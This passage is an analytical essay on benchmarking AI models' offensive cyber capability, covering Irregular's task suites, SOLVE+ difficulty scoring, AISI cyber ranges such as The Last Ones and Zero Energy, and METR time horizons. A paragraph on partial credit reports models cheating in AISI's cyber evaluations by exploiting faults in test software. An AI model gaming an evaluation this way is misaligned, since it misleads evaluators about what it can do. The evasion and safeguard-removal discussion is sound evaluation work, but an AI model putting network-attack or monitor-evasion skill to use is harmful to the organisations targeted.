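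Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that recent models had mostly saturated the company's single-task tests, but no model had yet solved any CyScenarioBench scenario. This matches Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro but may not be independent confirmation, because Irregular probably also supplied Google's end-to-end tasks.

The scenarios have since become the most informative part of the collection. Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same versions of all three suites.

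| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite tier | 0% | 0% |

No single row would have been enough. The first two show only that the tasks are too easy for Astra. The last shows only that neither model solved any of seven very hard challenges, and the true success rate on similar challenges could still be as high as 35%. The scenarios and the lower FrontierCyber tiers show a large improvement, with room for more.

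The scores in the evasion row stayed in the middle of the scale and did not improve. An earlier test makes it less likely that this is because the evasion tasks are a mixture of trivial ones and ones neither model can solve. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved all 22 Atomic tasks at least once, including every evasion task. Astra solved only 20, and the two it never solved must be evasion tasks, since it averaged 100% in the other two domains.

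Astra is much stronger than Sol overall, but it failed every attempt at two tasks that Sol had completed at least once. Sol may have had more attempts or slightly easier conditions, since its averages in the earlier test were 4 to 6 points higher in every domain. Even so, the results suggest that evasion depends partly on an ability that didn't improve with the others.

Evasion was part of Gemini 2.0 Flash's strongest skill in early 2025, but it is now Astra's weakest skill. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models come from different developers and the tasks may differ. Still, an evaluator who had dropped evasion in 2025 because models were already relatively good at it would have lost the only Atomic domain that still has room for improvement.

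### When the labels don't match the results

A grid works as intended only if the tasks in its harder rows are actually harder. The earlier results by tier showed that FrontierCyber's difficulty labels didn't reliably predict how well Sol and Astra would do.

The labels still carried some information, because the Easy challenges became much easier for the next model, even though the labels hadn't predicted which challenges Sol would find easy. On the logistic scale, Astra's gain over Sol was about 2.3 units on the Easy tier, 0.9 on Medium and 1.1 on Hard. If a single ability explained all the results, the gain would be the same in each tier. Perhaps many of the Easy challenges required one or two skills that Sol lacked and Astra had.

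Difficulty is particularly hard to predict when the targets are real systems. The designer of an artificial puzzle knows which flaw it contains and what the solver must do, but nobody knows in advance whether current software has a flaw to find. Even a heavily defended program may contain an obvious mistake that everyone has overlooked, and one that looks weak may have none.

Irregular therefore revises its difficulty estimates after each test, using the solutions and partial progress that models produce. This should put the rows in a better order for the next model, but it doesn't help much with the Elite challenges, because no model has solved one. They could be slightly harder than the Hard tier, far harder, or impossible.

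### One success or the average

Irregular's results also show that the scoring rule affects how long a suite stays useful, and by how much. In the earlier test, Sol and its predecessor GPT-5.5 both solved all 22 Atomic tasks at least once. By that measure the suite was saturated, yet on evasion the two models succeeded in only 56% and 54% of their attempts.

CyScenarioBench is approaching the same state. Astra has solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, so its successors can raise that count by only one. Its average success rate is 59%, which leaves room for a gain of up to 41 percentage points.

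The size of the effect depends on the number of attempts. With k attempts, a task has a 50% chance of being solved at least once when the success rate per attempt is

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/k)

The shift on the logistic scale is the distance between this value of p and 50%.

| Attempts per task | Success rate at which a task has a 50% chance of being solved at least once | Equivalent reduction in difficulty |
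|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 units |
| 10 | 6.7% | 2.6 units |
| 75 | 0.9% | 4.7 units |
| 200 | 0.3% | 5.7 units |

Counting a task as solved if any of 75 attempts succeeds has roughly the same effect as replacing every task with one that is 4.7 units easier. This is useful when a model scores near zero, because it reveals successes too rare to affect the average. Google DeepMind gives this as its reason for making more attempts with newer models. It is harmful when scores are near the maximum, because a model that succeeds one time in ten looks almost the same as one that always succeeds.

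The average also has the advantage of not rising just because the evaluator makes more attempts. Google's counts for its successive models would be easier to compare if it had also published averages. Both numbers come from the same runs, so there is little reason to publish only one.

### Scoring difficulty in advance

An evaluator has to decide which row a new task belongs to before any model has tried it. Irregular developed a scale called SOLVE to do this for tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic used the scale in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5, according to Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight*. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the scale to whole attacks.

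SOLVE+ covers six capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, operational security, social engineering, and planning and orchestration. Irregular divides these into 21 narrower capabilities and scores each one using a table that describes each level. For breadth of reconnaissance, a task scores 0 if it supplies all the information about the target. A task that scores 2 might require looking through a few pages of a known website, and one that scores 10 involves a hardened target with active defenses against reconnaissance. The designers assign the scores before any model attempts the task, and colleagues review the scores.

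For each step of an attack, a weighted average turns these detailed scores into one score per capability. If c₁ to cₙ are those scores, the score for the step is

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

Here n is 5, because Irregular scores planning separately for the attack as a whole. The last term offsets capabilities with a score of 0, each of which adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum. The hardest capability largely determines the result. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security has an overall score of 3.2, and one that scores 3.0 for both has an overall score of 3.7.

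Irregular then uses the same formula to combine the steps into a score for the whole attack, and adds one-fifth of the planning score. An attack with a total below 4 is Easy, meaning a newcomer to security research could do it. Attacks scoring from 4 to 6.9 are Medium, those from 7 to 8.9 are Hard, and those scoring 9 or more need top experts.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step attack that MITRE built from the known methods of APT29, a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scores 3.4 and one of the easiest scores 0.8, so every step would be Easy on its own. The planning score of 4.2 adds 0.84 points, and the total is 5.4, which is Medium. An evaluator could reasonably put the attack in the Medium row, but a model that fails it may be failing at steps a newcomer could do, or only at combining them into a full attack, so Irregular publishes the step scores alongside the total.

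The scale measures difficulty for people, which is easier to judge in advance than difficulty for models, but the two may differ. Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed because it got the details of commands wrong, which a skilled person can fix by checking the manual. SOLVE+ scores would be more convincing if Irregular showed how well they predict the success rates of several models.

Which capabilities to include is also open to dispute. Irregular leaves out malware development because most of it is ordinary software engineering, which other benchmarks test. Rodriguez and colleagues report it as a separate skill. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting grids have different columns, so their results can't be compared column by column.

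The SOLVE+ formula approximates the logistic model well for an AI model that is strong at every step. In the logistic model, the odds that an AI model of ability θ fails a step of difficulty b are e^(b−θ). When these odds are small for every step, the odds of failing at least one step are close to their sum, and the SOLVE+ formula roughly adds up exponentials in the same way.

It works badly for weaker models. This comparison assumes that one SOLVE+ point equals one unit on the logistic scale, which Irregular doesn't claim. Ten steps of difficulty 3.0 combine to a score of 5.3, not counting planning.

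| Ability of the model | Success rate per step | Whole attack, according to the combined score | Whole attack, multiplying the ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 5.3 | 91% | 50% | 37% |

A long attack is much harder for a model that is weak at the individual steps than the attack's combined score implies. An evaluator who puts long attacks and single tasks in the same row because they have the same score should therefore expect weaker models to do worse on the long attacks.

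### Whether separate skills combine

Testing each skill separately is useful for diagnosis, but a model that does well on every skill may still be unable to carry out an attack. According to Irregular, models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between routes or recover from their own mistakes. For instance, a model moving through a network has to keep track of which passwords open which machines, and single tasks rarely test that.

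Sol averaged 94%, 85% and 51% in the three Atomic domains but only 27% on the CyScenarioBench scenarios. This gap is not by itself evidence of a separate weakness in coordination, because multiplying the success rates of several steps could produce a drop of that size. For example, a scenario might have two network steps, two exploitation steps and one evasion step, all about as hard as the Atomic tasks. If the steps were independent, Sol would complete it 33% of the time and Astra 52%. Their actual scenario averages were 27% and 59%. The example is arbitrary, and ten real scenarios are too few for small differences to mean much.

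Irregular reported that Sol performed worse when a task required it to stay coherent over a long period or to make quick decisions. A short task would not reveal either weakness.

Comparisons across whole categories of test are harder to interpret. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines existing benchmarks into a similar grid of five categories of test and five levels of difficulty, from beginner to elite. Models scored about 70% on questions about security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in contests where they had to attack opponents' systems while defending their own.

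Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowing about security is different from being able to act on it. This is surely true, but the contests may also be harder than the questions, and a given model's contest results varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on the scaffold. They also describe the knowledge scores as saturated, but 70% is well short of the maximum, so "stagnant" would be more accurate if the top models can't be told apart at that level.

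To find out whether coordination is a separate problem, an evaluator can compare a model's success rate on a whole scenario with the estimate from the milestone method described earlier. If the whole-scenario rate is well below the estimate, the model has trouble linking the steps. For example, it may lose information it found earlier or lose track of its plan. If the two are about equal, the failures come from the steps themselves.

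## Counting the steps completed inside one long attack

Evaluators can give partial credit for a failed attack by defining its steps in advance and counting how many the model completes. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that pass-or-fail grading of capture-the-flag tasks had made progress hard to measure, and suggested either dividing tasks into predetermined checkpoints or having an automatic grader read the record of each run to find where the model got stuck.

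### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Two of AISI's cyber ranges have marked steps. The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network but no credentials. According to The Decoder, it then has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database. AISI's experts planted the weaknesses and arranged them into a chain of 32 steps.

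Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. Parts of the range are ordinary company IT systems.

Both ranges are easy targets by real-world standards. Nobody watches the network for intruders, and a model loses nothing by setting off an alarm.

### Progress without a finished run

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges. None finished either attack, so all seven would have scored zero on completion.

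With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Each generation of models completed more steps than the one before at the same budget. The best single run reached step 22.

The average number of steps completed can rise long before any run succeeds. In the earlier example with 32 equally hard steps, a model that improves from 80% to 90% success per step still rarely finishes a run, but the average number of steps it completes before its first failure rises from 4 to 9. Even a few runs would probably reveal that improvement.

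Step counts depend on the token budget as well as the model, so a count published without its budget is hard to interpret. Folkerts and colleagues found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%. A gain of that size would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, which fits the average of 16 that AISI later reported for it at 100 million tokens. For Opus 4.6, the tenfold budget therefore added about three-quarters as many steps as 18 months of new models had.

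On Cooling Tower, the most recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably, and they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, with a maximum of 3. Counting completed steps doesn't prevent near-zero scores if the first few steps are too hard. To compare the older models on this kind of attack, AISI would have needed easier steps at the start.

### The first finished runs

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 runs with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

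Most of Mythos Preview's six-step gain over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs it finished. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18, only two more than the average for Opus 4.6. The overall averages are therefore probably misleading, because they suggest a moderate improvement in every run.

The unfinished runs also suggest that the later steps are harder. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finished 30% of its runs would complete about 12 steps on average in the others. Mythos Preview averaged 18, so its failures seem to have come relatively late. This is an inference from two averages, and publishing where each run stopped would settle it. The wide spread between runs also makes the average imprecise, with a standard error of at least 2.2 steps.

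AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, a version saved after further training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10.

The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones isn't strong evidence of improvement by itself. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, a gap at least that large would arise about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concludes that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model, so evaluators should state which version they tested as well as the model's name.

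AISI has published two different figures for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and The Decoder both report 2 completed runs out of 10, from AISI's original evaluation. AISI's later post reports 3 out of 10 from its "latest testing" and doesn't explain the change.

AISI probably made ten new runs, although it may have rescored or replaced one of the old ones. Either way, the figures are statistically compatible. The Wilson intervals run from 6% to 51% for two successes and from 11% to 60% for three. If the true success rate were 25%, two and three would be the most likely results. GPT-5.5 seems to have finished about a quarter of its runs, and the second figure isn't good evidence that the model improved.

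### What one step is worth

A step count counts all steps equally, but the steps of The Last Ones require very different amounts of work. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for the 22 steps completed in the best run, out of 14 hours for the whole attack. That run completed 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work. By these estimates, an expert would average about 16 minutes per step on the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes on the last ten.

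AISI's later estimate of 20 hours for the whole attack doesn't remove the imbalance. If every step's time grows by the same proportion, each of the last ten still takes three times as long as each earlier step. If all the extra time belongs to the last ten, they take 84 minutes each.

Evaluators could weight each step by the hours an expert would need to complete it, which would lower the best run's score from 69% to 43%. But a step's difficulty for people is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for models. It would be fairer to base the weights on the share of model runs that pass each step after reaching it. Evaluators could not have calculated this share for the last steps before April 2026, because no run had reached them.

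A count also leaves out skills the model never had a chance to use. On Cooling Tower, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections before reaching the industrial steps, so its result on those steps was missing rather than zero. AISI warned that the model's failure to finish didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview showed that it could do the industrial steps when it finished the range. The results don't show whether this ability was new. The older version might already have had it but been unable to get through the IT sections. AISI could have tested this by starting the older version from a prepared state just past the point where it got stuck.

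It is also hard to tell why a model stops at a particular step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI notes that the step count doesn't show whether a model lacked the cyber skill needed for the next step or failed to sustain a plan over a long run. Fresh runs from step 11 would help here too. If GLM-5.2 then passed the next step, the length of the run was probably the problem.

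On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI compared it with, but it later fell behind Opus 4.6.

### When a model takes another route

A list of steps describes one route through the network, and a capable model may find another. If the model skips five steps, an evaluator who counts only observed steps would lower its score even though the attack was better. Crediting the skipped steps avoids this, but then the score includes steps the model never completed. Højmark and colleagues had the same problem when models found routes around the milestones in their tasks.

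One alternative is to count the machines a model takes over, by whatever route. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this in eight simulated networks with 156 machines in total. The model leaves a marker file on each machine it controls, and software checks for the files. If the task requires full administrative control, the file must be in a directory only an administrator can write to.

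The best system Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex agent software, completed 31.7% of the tasks that involve spreading through a network. With more concrete hints, which can include the network's layout and known flaws, it completed 46.3%. Difficulty finding a way through the network therefore explains some of the failures, but GPT-5.5 still failed more than half the tasks with the hints.

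The number of machines taken over in AgentCyberRange doesn't measure distance to a goal, because only three to six of the about 20 machines in a typical network are on the intended route. The others are decoys or supporting services. The scoring also changes what the model tries to do. Liu and colleagues tell it in the instructions that limited access to many machines usually scores better than full control of one. A real intruder who wants one particular database has little reason to spread out like that.

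Any form of partial credit can also reward steps that a model didn't earn. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches step 15 by exploiting a fault in the test software may get the same score as one that broke into the machines as intended. Graded scores make this harder to notice, because a few extra steps in the middle of a run may not attract the attention that a suspicious finish would. Evaluators therefore need to read at least some of the transcripts, especially when a model passes a step that had stopped every other model.

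### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

AISI predicted in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the most capable models. It then built a series of harder ones with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy is the hardest so far. Its design, construction and security work took five months, and the American security company SpecterOps helped build it.

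The simulated company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. AISI gave the models only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

The main difference from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no weaknesses for the models to find. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, the range tests whether a model can find and exploit an attack path in a network whose design security experts have reviewed. AISI couldn't be sure beforehand that such a path existed.

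| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Excluding that run seems reasonable and makes little difference. Eleven successes in eleven runs put the true success rate at 76% or more, by the method used earlier. Counting the lost run as a failure would lower that bound to 66%.

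AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. Some news coverage contrasted the five months it took to build the range with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a test with passing it. To compare the models with human attackers, people would have to attempt the range too.

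### Why the score jumped from none to all

Zero Energy had no planted route, so AISI couldn't mark steps along one. It could still have marked events that almost any successful attack would include, such as obtaining the first credential or taking control of the first of the three parts. Thesis9's detailed account mentions no intermediate milestones. The headline results count only complete solves, so they can't distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from any earlier model that would also have failed.

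According to Thesis9, AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say precisely how much harder. With milestones, AISI might also have been able to measure the difference.

Sol and GPT-6 Astra are much closer on other tests. On the long scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Sol averaged 27% and GPT-6 Astra 59%, a gain of about 1.4 units on the logistic scale. With the same gain on Zero Energy, a true success rate of at least 76% for GPT-6 Astra would imply at least 45% for Sol. At that rate, Sol would be unlikely to fail more than a few times in a row.

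Averaging may explain part of the discrepancy. Scores hardly change on scenarios that are very easy or very hard for both models, so an average can understate the gain on a scenario of intermediate difficulty. AISI also notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The Astra models may also have had an ability that Sol lacked. AISI said that both carried out original security research in the range. They formed hypotheses about the defended systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, which models could get through with known techniques. If Zero Energy can't be solved without such research, Sol may have failed because it couldn't do it. Milestones before and after the research would show whether Sol failed at that point.

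### The conditions of the test

A configuration error made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. According to Zorz, a fault in the network's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no credentials, but AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already has a foothold.

If all three models had the same advantage, the error doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed. But because of the error, the results are weak evidence of how well the models can break in from outside. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges assumed the attacker already had initial access, so the error removed much of what an outside starting point was supposed to add.

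AISI's planned fix will also make the score more informative. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. If a model fails from outside but succeeds from the foothold, evaluators could tell that the break-in is the obstacle, which they couldn't learn from a single score from the outside start.

Zero Energy ran automated protection software on its machines, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. The results therefore don't show whether the models could stay hidden or keep their access on a monitored network. Ghanem said he would probably want to check first whether a model could avoid being caught by monitoring.

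Active defenders might also bring the scores back below 100%. Evasion was GPT-6 Astra's weakest area in Irregular's short tasks, so the model could well fail some runs if an alarm ended the attempt. AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses. These would add difficulty where the leading models still have room to improve, which is more useful than lengthening the same kind of attack.

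AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the models in public use. This is the right choice for a capability evaluation, but it means the 100% scores don't measure what an ordinary customer could achieve with GPT-6.2 Astra. They are more relevant to someone who has access without the safeguards or has found a way around them.

Other differences from a real company could make the test easier or harder. The network was small, with no cloud services, old systems or real users, so a model had less to search through but also fewer possible ways in. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, both of which made the attack easier. But the models had no internet access. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that better scaffolds, larger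 budgets or human guidance could improve them.

### Cost and time once every run succeeds

Success rates on Zero Energy don't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solve was 61% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and its median time was 64% lower. Neither measure has a maximum score, as a success rate does, because an attack can almost always become cheaper or faster.

The difference in time probably matters more to defenders. Few attackers who would pay $168 to break into a research company would be put off by $429. But cutting a typical attack from nearly two days to 15 hours would give a security team much less time to notice it.

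These medians come from only 11 and 12 runs, and runs by the same model vary a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about a third of its median time and cost about $50, against a median of $168. Reports should therefore give the range of individual runs alongside the medians. Quoting only the fastest run, as some headlines did, makes the typical attack look about three times as fast as it was.

Cost is also a poor measure of ability when models have different prices. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved in every attempt:

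| Models compared | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 and $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about 45 times less than Opus 4.5, but it didn't get as far in The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. Its low cost mostly reflects its price per token. The two Astra models come from the same developer, and the newer one is faster as well as cheaper, so price alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Faster hardware could still account for some of it. Tokens per solve would be a better measure of efficiency, because a developer can't lower it by changing prices or adding computers. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per solve.

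When models fail some of their runs, the cost of a successful run alone can also mislead. A model might succeed only on the occasions when it happens to find a quick route. The fairer figure is the expected cost of getting one success:

expected cost per success = average cost per run / success rate

A 100-million-token run of The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. If a model with the same cost per run finished 30% of its runs, each success would cost about $283 on average, including the cost of failed runs.

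The formula doesn't help when a model never succeeds. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from zero to 26%, so one success would cost at least about $330, with no upper limit. Evaluators can therefore use cost to compare models that always succeed, but they still need partial credit or easier tasks to compare models that always fail.

Evaluators can also calculate a success rate from completion times by counting only the runs that succeeded before a chosen deadline. With a 15.4-hour limit on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in about half its runs instead of all of them, and GPT-6 Astra in fewer than half. Evaluators can repeat this for several deadlines using the existing records, although a model told about a deadline might have worked differently.

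## Difficulty scales that outlast a single benchmark

Step counts and completion times can distinguish models on one cyber range, but they can't be compared across ranges. Step 15 of The Last Ones, for example, has no counterpart in Zero Energy. To follow models over several years, evaluators need a difficulty scale that covers tasks from many tests, including tests nobody has built yet. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks from the scores of models tested on several of them.

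### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks take people from one second to more than 20 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks under the same conditions as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR estimates the length of tasks that no one has completed.

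Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty. The equation in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. It succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so its 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

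Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of three lengths:

| Task length | Successes out of 10 | Predicted for a model with twice the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 8.9 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 6.7 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 3.3 |

A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. The model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

The model's total score is 50%, but that depends on which tasks the evaluator included. Adding ten one-minute tasks would raise the expected score to about 62%, and adding ten 32-hour tasks would lower it to about 39%. The horizon would stay at about two hours in both cases, because it depends on the task length at which the model starts to fail.

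### What the horizon does and doesn't measure

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

A model with a two-hour horizon can reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern in METR's data for 26 models. A model's attempts at a given task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas about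 60% would be expected if the attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than including another task of similar length.

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This holds well for METR's software tasks as a whole, but Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

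Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. A co-author of the original paper, writing for METR (2026), reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter. A reported horizon should therefore name its domain, because a long horizon in software doesn't establish a long one in cyberattacks.

### AISI's suite runs out of long tasks

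A time horizon has no maximum, but the tasks used to measure it have a maximum length. If β is 1, a model with a 32-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon succeeds on 89%. With ten such tasks, the expected difference is about one success, so an evaluator whose longest tasks take eight hours could easily miss the doubling.

AISI has this problem with the suite of short, self-contained cyber tasks it uses to estimate horizons. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

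These results barely constrain the 80% horizon, which is the one AISI reports. If the six tasks are a random sample of long cyber tasks, and a model either always or never solves a given task, then solving all six is compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%, by the method used earlier for Zero Energy. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon could then be below eight hours or many times longer than 12. More attempts at the same six tasks wouldn't narrow this range.

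If a model solves every task, its success curve never falls as tasks get longer, so the best estimate of its horizon is infinite. For the same reason, a model with no successes gets an ability estimate of minus infinity. AISI keeps its horizon estimates finite by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. It says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate horizons.

### What the token cap preserves and gives up

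The token cap lets AISI compare models over time. If a 2024 model had 2.5 million tokens and a 2026 model had 100 million, nobody could tell how much of the difference in their results came from the budget. Rerunning the old models with a larger budget would solve this only for models still available.

The drawback, which AISI acknowledges, is that the token cap and AISI's simple scaffold both understate what the models can do. Attackers can use as many tokens as they can afford, so for a safety decision the time horizon measured under the cap is only a lower bound.

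The cap can also distort the trend. AISI and Irregular found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so a small fixed budget probably hides part of the improvement between generations. But a cap can exaggerate improvement too. If a developer trains a model to do the same work with fewer tokens, its capped horizon gets longer even though it can't solve anything new.

I think the cap is reasonable for tracking a trend, provided that readers also see uncapped results.

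AISI partly provides these by testing models on its cyber ranges with up to 100 million tokens. The cap is also only a temporary fix, since Mythos Preview already scores close to 100% on the longest tasks with it in place. Longer tasks would help more than lowering the cap further, which would make the results even less representative of what an attacker could achieve.

### Doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months

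AISI uses the horizons mainly to estimate how fast cyber capability is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

If any single model is left out, the second estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on one unusual release. That range isn't a full margin of error, though, because every model took the same tasks. If AISI had overestimated all the human times by half, the doubling time wouldn't change, but overestimating only the times for long tasks would make recent models look too capable and growth look too fast. This second error is quite possible, because AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks.

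Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it's unclear whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The suite also measures their horizons less well than any others, so its results are much stronger evidence that they beat the trends than of how far they beat them.

METR's software results give some independent support. AISI uses them to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, at the same 80% success rate.

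### METR extends its suite

METR has had to extend its task suite twice in 2026. The January update, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| 50% horizon of GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
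| 50% horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The additional long tasks made the estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon much more precise, but they also changed the trend. The ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-4's rose from 54 to 91, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Even when human time is the common unit, two sets of tasks with the same human times can differ in how hard they are for models.

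The larger suite was nearly saturated within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time.

When a model's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate starts to depend on tasks that should be irrelevant. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record.

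The cause is the steepness of the curve. A few unexpected failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. A curve that crosses 80% at 70 minutes reaches 50% at 4.7 hours if its steepness, β, is 1, but at nearly 12 hours if β is 0.6. Normally, failures on long tasks would correct the curve, but the suite had no task longer than 30 hours. METR found that giving all models the same steepness predicted unseen results best.

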